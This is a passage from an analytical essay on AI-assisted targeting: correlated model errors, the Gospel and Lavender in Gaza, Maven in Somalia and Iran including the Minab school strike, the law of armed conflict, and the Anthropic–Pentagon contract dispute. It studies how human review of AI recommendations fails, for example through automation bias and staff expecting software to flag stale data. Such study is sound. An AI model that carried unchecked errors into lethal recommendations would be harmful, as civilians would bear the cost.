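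Small Wars Journal attributes the Patriot shootdown of the British Tornado to one battery's identification system, and contrasts it with a future error that would recur wherever forces ran the same AI model. The contrast is too sharp, because the over-broad classification rules that the Royal Air Force inquiry criticised do not seem to have been limited to one battery. But the number of users sharing a system has grown. Maven has replaced several older analysis systems, so staff can no longer detect a fault by noticing that two of those systems disagree.

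Sharing one model also has advantages, because one correction can repair every later case and a single good model may make fewer errors on average than ten mediocre ones. Economists and computer scientists call reliance on one model "algorithmic monoculture". According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off than independent, less consistent judges would.

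### Asking a second model

A headquarters might have a second program check every nomination. If each program is wrong in about 2 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in fewer than one case in 1,000. But if the second is wrong in about half of the cases that the first gets wrong, both will be wrong in about ten cases in 1,000.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. The overlap was larger between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies. Using the two best models to check each other may therefore catch fewer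 errors than expected.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running the same model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and they tended to be right or wrong together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from three companies on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations probably overstate how alike the models are, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

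These experiments used exam questions and forecasts, not radar tracks. They also didn't test what happens when the data both programs read is wrong. If the database lists a school as a barracks, two entirely different models may agree that it is a barracks.

### Who could notice a shared fault

A reviewer would spot some shared faults within the first few nominations, such as software that labelled every cow a tank. The dangerous faults leave each file looking normal, as the embassy's did. Twenty reviewers with 50 files each may all check coordinates against the same wrong map and find that they match. More time would let them compare the coordinates with the map more carefully, but that would not by itself reveal that the map is wrong.

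The software is unlikely to flag its own errors. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that armed forces generally lack tools to detect AI failures automatically, and that a program can report a wrong classification with high confidence. They also worry that staff will check less, believing that the system "already cross-checks everything".

A small team could find such faults by checking a few random cases against evidence from outside the system, such as a fresh image, a separate map or a call to somebody who knows the town. If a fault spoils every case, one good check will expose it. If it spoils one case in ten, 22 random checks have about a 90 per cent chance of including a bad one. At an hour each, those checks would take about as much work as spending 72 seconds on each of 1,000 cases. They would miss most errors that occur independently, so the headquarters would still need ordinary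 review.

The team would also need the power to stop strikes. In 1999 an intelligence officer heard by chance that the embassy building had been nominated as a target, and remembered that the supply agency was a block away from it. He telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike, then left for training. When he called again on 7 May, the aircraft were on their way. The staff in Europe later said they had understood him to mean that the building was still a legitimate target. No senior manager who might have intervened heard of his doubts.

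### Harm that no single file shows

Some harm arises even when every file is accurate. Suppose a district has five pumping stations and needs three to keep its taps running. Five teams each plan a strike at the same time, and each strike will cut power to a different station. Each file correctly records that four stations will still work, and each approver accepts the loss of one. By evening the district has no water, and its hospital may have to close. The danger grows as more strikes are planned at once, because more files then rely on conditions that other strikes are about to change. Whether the law counts such harm strike by strike or in total is a separate question.

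To see the problem, staff would need a map of which services work now, how many people depend on them and what the pending strikes would do to them. Maven's map marks schools and hospitals, but the blue outline around a hospital doesn't show whether it has water. Published descriptions of the system do not mention a running total of the strikes' effects on services.

Strike plans can also conflict. One team may plan to destroy a bridge an hour after another has told civilians to leave across it. A shared schedule of strikes, warnings and evacuation routes would reveal the conflict. Air planners already have part of such a schedule, since they issue an airspace plan with each air tasking order. But according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the American military's shared display mainly shows where units are.

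A campaign can also drift from its purpose. Suppose commanders want to stop missile launches, but their software finds supply trucks more easily than launchers. Staff strike what they find, and each truck is a lawful target. After a month, four-fifths of the strikes have hit trucks and the enemy is launching as many missiles as before. Commanders could see this by comparing launches per day with a breakdown of targets. Maven's stored records could supply the breakdown, but somebody has to decide what counts as progress. The number of targets struck is a poor measure of it. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute, but that total alone does not measure how far they had reduced Iran's ability to project power abroad, which was the stated aim.

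### Three things to understand

An approver may therefore understand a case well without understanding the system that produced it or the campaign it belongs to. Different people could take charge of each:

| What to understand | Typical question | Who could be responsible | What they would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case | Is this truck a launcher, and who is nearby? | The approver, with analysts and a lawyer | The original sources, including evidence against the nomination |
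| The system | Where do the data, models and cut-offs fail, and what changed this week? | A chief evaluator in the headquarters | Outside evidence, and authority to pause every affected case |
| The campaign | What are the strikes doing together, and do they serve the aim? | The joint force commander, with planning and assessment staff | Current damage, pending strikes and a measure of progress |

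American doctrine already assigns the first and third jobs, at least in outline, but no one is clearly responsible for the second. Palantir's engineers know the software, the people who build applications on it choose the language models, and intelligence agencies maintain the databases. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend putting data and evaluation teams in the combatant commands to support the development of such software. Those teams could do the second job if commanders also let them halt strikes.

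Overseeing an agent would take different skills from approving targets. Davidovic points out that the overseer judges whether the agent is working properly, not whether a particular truck is a launcher. A good targeting officer might be poor at this, and someone who does it well might lack targeting knowledge, such as what a launcher crew does before it fires.

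## What happened in Gaza, Somalia and Iran

Outsiders can't test human review in a war the way an experimenter can, by planting wrong answers and counting the people who accept them. Only the armed force knows what its software proposed and how long anyone looked at it, and it seldom publishes either. Outside knowledge of Gaza, Somalia and Iran comes from official statements, anonymous insiders and investigators who start with the people killed and work backwards. The official figures mostly cover how many targets a force found or struck, while claims about how carefully people reviewed those targets come almost entirely from the anonymous insiders.

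### Gaza: finding enough targets

The Israeli Air Force ran out of targets in Gaza during the 2014 war. In 2019 the Israeli military created a targeting division of hundreds of officers and soldiers to maintain the supply of targets. The division uses a program called the Gospel, which searches surveillance data for buildings, equipment and people that seem to belong to the enemy. An analyst receives its recommendations and decides whether to pass them on.

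Officials' public claims about the Gospel concern how fast it produces targets. Aviv Kohavi, who commanded the Israeli military until 2023, said that the division produced 100 targets a day in the war of May 2021, up from 50 a year, which is roughly a 700-fold increase. That increase probably describes the whole division's output, because the Gospel reportedly supplied only about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in the 11-day war. A lecturer told the American broadcaster NPR that 20 intelligence officers might find 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel found 200 in 10 to 12 days, which would make the software 50 to 120 times as fast.

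After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the pace rose again. The Israeli military said in early November that the division had identified more than 12,000 targets, and by mid-December it said it had struck more than 22,000. NPR could not establish how many of them had come from the Gospel.

According to a review of the 2021 war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, the program's training data included targets but not candidates that analysts had examined and ruled out, because staff had discarded those records. The program therefore had few examples of buildings that were not targets to learn from. In 1999, the CIA's databases similarly listed targets but not places to avoid.

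A second system, Lavender, identifies people as potential targets. In April 2024 +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call published the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers, which was also shared with The Guardian. The officers said that Lavender had at one point linked 37,000 Palestinian men to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The army approved it for recommending targets after staff checked a sample of its output and found about 90 per cent of it correct. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each name and handling dozens a day, and said, "I had zero added-value as a human." According to the testimony, the main check was whether the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

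The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It said the officers were describing a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its directives require analysts to examine every target independently.

Both sides agree that a database existed and that people made the decisions, but they disagree about whether those people examined each name independently. Six officers gave similar accounts, which is better evidence than a single account, but people outside the military cannot tell how many other officers worked the same way. The military's reply describes what its directives require, but officers could have ignored them.

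Other evidence is firmer but covers less. In 2026 Haaretz obtained internal military documents about software that Israel had installed on its Hermes drones. The software detects and classifies objects during flight and selects which information to send to headquarters, so some filtering happens before any analyst sees an image. The drones' flight hours rose fivefold during the war. The documents confirm that the capability existed, but Haaretz's account gives no error rates or review times.

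### Twenty seconds, or twenty civilians

The 20-second review became the best-known detail of the war's targeting, and many readers took it as the explanation for the deaths. Unless the officer had a great deal of other work, the volume of names did not force the reviews to be so short. The officer's 60 names took 20 minutes at 20 seconds each. At five minutes each, they would have taken five hours, which is a heavy but possible load. The short reviews reflected a choice about how much care low-ranking suspects deserved. Another source defended the practice, saying that low-ranking militants did not justify the staff and time, so officers accepted the software's mistakes.

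Commanders also chose how many civilian deaths they would accept. The officers told +972 that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed 15 or 20 for one junior fighter, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. A program called "Where's Daddy?" tracked suspects until they came home, and the army often bombed them there. For junior fighters it typically used unguided bombs, which could destroy the whole building, because it did not want to waste expensive ones. An official told The Guardian that in earlier wars the army had not usually attacked the homes of junior fighters.

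In December 2024, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, The New York Times described an order from the first day of the Gaza war that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. The Israeli military acknowledged changing its rules after the October 7 attack but said it had continued to follow the law.

The rules on bystander deaths could matter more than the time spent reviewing each target. Suppose an army bombs 100 suspects at home, ten of them civilians whom the software listed by mistake, and each strike also kills two civilian bystanders, a tenth of what the order allowed. The strikes kill 210 civilians. A perfect reviewer would stop the ten mistaken strikes and save 30 of them. The other 180 would still die, because they were near men whom the software had identified correctly.

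The accounts of Gaza therefore imply different causes for the deaths. Slower checks would have prevented many of them if hasty review was the main problem, but few if the rules were. If the Israeli military is right that its analysts examined every target properly, the deaths resulted from deliberate human judgments and had little to do with software.

The second explanation fits the evidence best, but the software still plays an important part in it. Permission to risk 20 civilians for a junior fighter has limited effect if analysts can find only 50 targets a year, but with 37,000 names on a list, officers could use that permission thousands of times.

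Software also helped staff apply the rules. A senior Israeli military source told The Guardian that an algorithm estimated how many civilians were still in a building and displayed the result as green, yellow or red. The source called the measurement very accurate. But if a family returned after the estimate, the officer would approve the strike based on an outdated count.

### Somalia: before and after Maven

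In December 2017, Project Maven's recognition models reached an airbase in Somalia, where American special forces were fighting the insurgent group al-Shabaab. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm increased after the software arrived, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. The Intercept published the same analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

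The American military keeps secret how many of its strikes Maven aided, so outside researchers can sort strikes by date but not by whether anyone used the software. That makes it hard to separate Maven's effects from those of other changes at about the same time, of which there were many in Somalia.

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which freed commanders from some of the limits set by President Obama. American strikes rose from about 35 in 2017 to more than 60 in 2019. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars of the time.

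More strikes would cause more civilian harm even if nothing else changed. Dividing the harm by the number of strikes would correct for this, but not for looser rules, which could make each strike more dangerous by letting commanders attack on weaker evidence. Closer attention from journalists and human rights groups could also raise the number of recorded deaths even if the actual number stayed the same.

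Manson found that analysts in Somalia soon gave up on the boxes Maven drew, which were often wrong. Since they ignored the software, it can't have done much harm or good, which is another reason to doubt that it caused most of the increase.

The analysis is more useful as a test of the opposite claim, that AI makes strikes more precise. If Maven had sharply reduced civilian harm, the totals should show some sign of it, unless the new rules and faster pace obscured the effect. A stronger study would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. Comparing countries by when Maven was introduced is less promising, because Manson dates its introduction in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to the same month.

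Shabibi also describes a strike in which the software's role is much clearer. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was aimed at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the analysts had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

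The software correctly detected a vehicle at Barisha, but it could not show who was inside, and the commander had very little time to find out. Without the detection, the three men might have driven past unnoticed.

### Iran: a strike every 86 seconds

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with Maven's help, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The Washington Institute reports that the total passed 13,000 within 38 days, while O'Connor says it did so after about a month. Admiral Cooper said in the second week of the campaign that humans always make the final decision on what to shoot.

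There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so 1,000 strikes a day means one every 86 seconds on average. It is tempting to conclude that somebody had 86 seconds to consider each target. But the interval is only throughput turned upside down, and it does not reveal how long any one case took. Many people work in parallel. If 50 teams had shared the work around the clock, each taking one target at a time, they would have had far longer:

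| Period | Targets struck | Average interval | Time per target with 50 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 72 minutes |
| All 38 days | 13,000 | 4 minutes 13 seconds | 3.5 hours |

The number of teams here is invented, since Central Command has not said how many people reviewed targets.

Staff can also do much of the work before a war starts. Officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years and reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. On the first day, an approver might therefore have confirmed a target in seconds after analysts had spent weeks on it. Later in the war, as staff used up the prepared list, a larger share of targets were probably newly identified. The average interval grew from 86 seconds to more than four minutes, but the time people spent preparing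 each target may well have shrunk.

Accounts from people involved in an internal Pentagon review, though anonymous, are better evidence of haste than the strike count because they concern the time people actually had. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises what they told Bloomberg. They said that an order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, and that staff used Maven to cut the time for building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes.

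Preparing target files early also carries a risk, because they can go out of date before they are used. One site that American missiles hit on the first morning had been part of a military compound when analysts first recorded it, but by 2026 it had been a primary school for years.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern town of Minab stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. On the morning of 28 February its staff learned that the war had begun and started sending the children home. Many parents had half an hour or less to collect them. After the first missile hit, the principal moved a group of pupils into a prayer room, and the second missile struck that room, according to Just Security.

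Airwars (2026) identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. A UN fact-finding mission later reported the same totals. In April the local prosecutor revised an earlier Iranian figure of 168 deaths to 156, including a six-month-old fetus. Some news reports in the first weeks gave figures as high as 175. The later counts are close and come from organisations with quite different interests, so the scale of the deaths is no longer in serious doubt.

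The evidence that American forces fired the missiles is also strong. Fragments matched the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States was known to operate in this war, and a video showed a Tomahawk hitting the naval base next door that day. An initial internal inquiry found American forces likely responsible, according to a 5 March Reuters report that Stewart and Ali (2026) cited in July in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

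President Trump at first suggested that Iran had done it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said only that the Pentagon was investigating and that "we never target civilians", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Admiral Cooper later testified that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. By early July the administration had not directly accepted blame, although a US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site.

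In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible and that the strike was a war crime (Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). The mission rejected the possibility that a missile meant for the base had gone astray (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). Amnesty International had also concluded that guided weapons struck the school directly, along with 12 other structures in the compound next door.

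Aiming a missile at the building doesn't show that anyone knew it was a school, because staff who believed it was part of the base would also have aimed at it. If they approved the compound as a single case, they may have given the school the same label as the buildings around it, but nobody has published the approval.

### What was wrong with the data

The most detailed account of the school's target file comes from Bloomberg's investigation, which Erfan relays. American databases still listed the site as a military facility. Walls and separate entrances seem to have cut the school off from the base by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a program that wasn't linked to the main target database.

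Intelligence officers are supposed to check old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies much of the military's target information, against newer imagery. The agency had paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy, according to The New York Times (2026), which may help explain why nobody had updated the old entry. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)).

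Before the Minab strike, Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff, the people most likely to ask about a school, by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these staff reviewed the site before the strike.

Checking recent imagery would have taken little work compared with the campaign. At ten minutes each, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, which 21 people could complete in one eight-hour shift. That is slightly more people than the whole department still employed to prevent civilian harm. Some sites would have needed much longer, but a football pitch and playground markings are visible at a glance in the right image.

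### What Maven had to do with it

Within days of the school strike in Iran, critics blamed the AI software. In March, however, anonymous sources told Semafor that people were at fault, and Semafor concluded that the early speculation about AI had been wrong (Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Investigators were still examining AI's role at the time, and Central Command declined to comment on it.

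Bloomberg's sources later said that Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in its recommendations, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Some of them expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. Psychologists use the term "error of omission" for missing a problem because an automated system did not flag it.

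These accounts can be reconciled. People had created the wrong entry and failed to correct it, and Maven then carried it into a list of recommended targets. Woodcock and Dorsey similarly argue that AI may amplify faulty intelligence it did not create. According to Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blamed AI outright, but this overstates the findings he describes, which also include the old data and the staff cuts. Lawfare argues that the problem is the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, not the presence of AI in it.

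Published evidence does not show whether the strike would have happened without Maven. Staff working by hand from the same database might well have chosen the same building, as the CIA and its reviewers did with the Chinese embassy even though they had weeks to consider it. But a smaller staff compiling a list over several days might have chosen fewer targets or checked a more recent image. The Decoder reported that the language model inside Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but that is not evidence that it suggested this one.

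General David Petraeus, a former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even the accounts most critical of Maven do not contradict this. An approver whose file described the school as a Guard Corps facility could have made a real decision and still had no reason to refuse.

The staff expected the software to find stale data, but Palantir, which built it, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and the military has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

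The new checks may well prevent another strike like the one on Minab. But Maven still cannot correct the military's main databases by itself, and staff now have more reason to assume nothing is wrong when it flags no problem.

### An investigation without a report

The Pentagon assigned its formal inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first draft of the report in April and Central Command then held on to it, according to CNN reporting carried by Egypt Independent (2026). On 13 July a group of Democratic senators asked for the findings within a week. In September officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months.

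In a letter on 13 October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to give a publication date for the Minab school report by 26 October. On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest (Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026)). No news of its publication had appeared by early December.

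### What the secret records could settle

Much of the disagreement about these wars concerns facts that a headquarters could record. A log of which files Israeli officers opened, and for how long, would help test the claim of 20-second reviews. A list of the strikes that Maven aided in Somalia would let researchers compare them with the other strikes there. In Iran, Maven's records might show whether the school was targeted from an old list or a new recommendation, and whether anyone opened a recent picture of it.

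Review times alone could still be misleading, because a quick final approval may follow days of checking by others. It is more useful to know the total time people spent on a case and what they consulted.

Rejection rates are also hard to interpret. If one headquarters rejects 50 of 1,050 nominations and another rejects 2,000 of 3,000, both approve 1,000 targets. The second may have more careful reviewers or worse software. To tell which, an investigator would have to check a sample of both the approved and the rejected nominations against independent evidence.

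Without such checks, outsiders cannot estimate how often the strikes on Iran hit the wrong target. If 0.2 per cent of the 13,000 were mistakes, there were 26, and if 2 per cent were, there were 260. Journalists and investigators examined Minab closely because so many children died there. A mistaken strike that destroyed an empty warehouse would probably appear in the official total as another target struck.

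## What the law requires before a strike and who answers after it

A strike on the wrong target is not always unlawful. Under the law of armed conflict, courts and investigators judge attackers by what they knew and could have found out at the time. An army that bombs a school believing it is a barracks may have committed a serious violation or made an honest mistake, depending largely on how well its staff checked the target.

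The fullest set of rules on attacks is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have never ratified it, but its central rules are also customary law, which binds every state. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), customary law requires armed forces to take all feasible precautions to verify targets, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military.

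### The attacker's duties

The duty of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite advantage at the time. A former barracks now used as a school fails this test. In case of doubt, Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian and a school or house as a civilian object. The Pentagon's law of war manual has contained a similar presumption since July 2023.

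Proportionality applies when the target is lawful but civilians are nearby. It forbids an attack if the civilian harm planners expect is "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" they anticipate. The test is what a reasonable person would have expected beforehand, so a strike that kills nobody can still be unlawful.

The duty to take precautions is the most practical of the three. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if they learn that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

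### Can one approval cover many strikes?

None of these rules requires a separate signature for each target. A commander can lawfully approve a list if staff have checked every entry, as they should in deliberate targeting. But a check goes out of date, because legality depends on how the enemy uses the building on the day of the attack. The entry for the school in Minab, for example, had been correct when analysts first made it.

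A commander might instead approve a category, such as "missile launchers in this valley". Launchers are military by nature, so any object that is in fact a launcher there is a lawful target. A lorry or a house is military only if the enemy puts it to military use, so "lorries on the northern road" would include many that nobody may attack. Even with launchers, the commander leaves it to the analyst or program applying the category to decide whether a particular truck is one.

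Software settings raise a harder problem. Suppose a commander approves a cut-off score for identifying fighters, and tests show that 90 per cent of the people above it are fighters. If 1,000 people score above the cut-off, the commander knows that about 100 are civilians but not which ones. That error rate is a reason to check each person further whenever possible, and applying the cut-off is not such a check. One could argue that attacking any one of them rests on a reasonable belief, since each is nine times as likely to be a fighter as a civilian, but the duty to do everything feasible would then have little effect.

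Proportionality is difficult to settle in advance because expected civilian harm and military advantage both vary from target to target. Two expected civilian deaths may be acceptable in a strike on a launcher about to fire on a city but excessive in a strike on a supply truck. A fixed ceiling, such as the 20 civilians that Israeli officers could reportedly risk in a strike, leaves out that comparison. American thresholds for civilian harm instead determine how senior the person making the judgment must be. Approving a whole category of targets in advance makes most sense when the judgment would be the same every time, as with warships far from any civilian vessel.

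The duty to cancel a strike lasts until the weapon hits or can no longer be stopped, so advance approval cannot satisfy it. Someone has to be able to receive new information about each pending strike and act on it. This work grows with the number of strikes pending at once. A staff with 200 approved strikes pending owes this duty for each of them, even if it approved them all with one signature.

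### What is feasible at a pace the attacker chose

States generally define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Lawyers disagree about whether the attacker's own tempo is one of those circumstances.

Armed forces can reasonably argue that a staff with 72 person-seconds for each nomination meets its duty by using those seconds well. Commanders legitimately seek speed and surprise, since a slow attack on air defences would give the enemy time to move them and shoot down more aircraft. In 2000 a committee that reviewed NATO's air war for the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence, but that failures in a small number of cases do not necessarily show that their precautions were inadequate.

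Critics reply that the duty also binds planners, who choose how many targets to strike and how many reviewers to employ. Halving the pace would give each nomination 144 person-seconds of review. If an armed force could cite its own tempo as an excuse, it could reduce its legal duties by buying faster software. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that non-governmental organisations fear the pace of AI-enabled operations may prevent forces from taking all feasible precautions.

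The critics are more convincing about targets that will still be there tomorrow. An attacker has to decide quickly about a launcher that will drive off in forty minutes, but usually loses little by waiting for a recent image of a warehouse, unless the plan depends on hitting several sites together. The committee's tolerance of a few failures is also harder to accept when there are many targets. A 1 per cent failure rate would have meant nine wrong targets in NATO's 1999 campaign, but it would mean 130 among the 13,000 targets that American forces struck in Iran.

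### One strike or the whole campaign

Protocol I applies proportionality to "an attack", and states disagree about how much that word covers. When they ratified the treaty, Britain, Germany and several other NATO members declared that they would assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole rather than of its isolated parts. The statute of the International Criminal Court similarly refers to the "overall" advantage. Assessing the whole attack makes sense for a raid in which one aircraft bombs a decoy to draw fire away from another, because the strike on the decoy achieves nothing by itself.

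In the *Kupreškić* judgment of January 2000, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal suggested that repeated attacks, each of doubtful legality, might be unlawful because of their cumulative effect on civilians. But a few months later, the committee on the NATO campaign wrote that a series of lawful attacks does not become a crime merely because there are many of them.

The choice of scope matters when a headquarters plans hundreds of strikes. Suppose 300 strikes on supply trucks are each expected to kill two bystanders and together to weaken an offensive. Every strike will pass if the staff weigh the advantage of the whole campaign against two deaths, but none will if they weigh one truck against 600 deaths. A fair comparison must use the same scope on both sides, either one truck against two deaths or the weakened offensive against 600.

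An approver who judges strikes one at a time should still consider what they know about the others. In the earlier example of five pumping stations, an approver who knows that four other strikes are pending should expect the fifth to leave the district without water. That harm counts even under the narrower reading. The practical difficulty is that the approver has to learn of the other four strikes in time.

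### What current rules say about human involvement

In the United States, the main text is the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A Pentagon official told the news site NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, instead reads the directive as requiring a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. The directive's wording supports this second reading, since it sets out a process for approving weapons that select and engage targets by themselves.

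The directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so it may not cover programs that only nominate targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update to the directive by 3 September 2026, but the 2023 edition still appears to be the latest public text. The memorandum does little to clarify human involvement in targeting. Its accountability section makes commanders answerable for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties, but does not mention foreign civilians.

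Congress may go further. The House's draft defence bill would make the Pentagon write rules for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, these include systems for target development and strike recommendations. The Senate's version covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. Just Security says it would require that commanders or operators be able to supervise, intervene in or stop the use of force, and would have the Pentagon sort systems into two tiers by how much human judgment they need. Neither draft sets a minimum time per decision or a maximum number of cases. The two chambers still had to agree on a common text, which usually passes in December or January.

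More than 50 states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It covers military AI in general, including decision support. States that endorse it undertake to keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command, and to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and each state judges for itself whether its training is good enough.

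A UN expert group in Geneva has discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which makes decisions by consensus. In September 2026 the group adopted a report that the United States and Russia had weakened, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). At the convention's Review Conference in November, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" or any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions".

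After a night of concessions, the states agreed on 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. Løvold, who favours binding rules, concludes that supporters will have to pursue them elsewhere. States did this with anti-personnel mines, which a separate treaty has banned since the late 1990s. But even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not have covered Maven, because Maven leaves the decision to a person. Countries still have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

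Critics raised the problem of volume at a hearing in Washington on 16 September, warning that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it, Oliverio reported. If "authenticate" means confirming that the software has identified a target correctly, the critics were describing a failure of the duty to verify. A rule that merely requires human approval would not prevent that failure.

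### Anthropic's contract limits

A supplier can also try to limit how an armed force uses its software. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion, Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to add "any lawful use" wording to AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept.

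Anthropic refused on 26 February. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Amodei said that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence but that current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous ones. On 3 March Hegseth declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

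Anthropic went to court in two cities because the department had used two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one. The majority found the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk.

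On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request still seems to have been undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

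The Pentagon's position has some force, because elected governments and their laws normally decide how an army fights, and an army cannot easily depend on software that a company might restrict during a war. Trump's June memorandum therefore requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system troops depend on or prevent its use. Anthropic's side can answer that a maker knows its product's weaknesses, and that "any lawful use" excludes very little when American rules permit autonomous weapons after a senior review.

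The disputed limit would have had little effect on the targeting described so far. The Pentagon is not publicly known to have used Claude in an autonomous weapon, and the contract's ban did not stop it from using Claude to analyse intelligence in Maven.

### From the analyst to the commander

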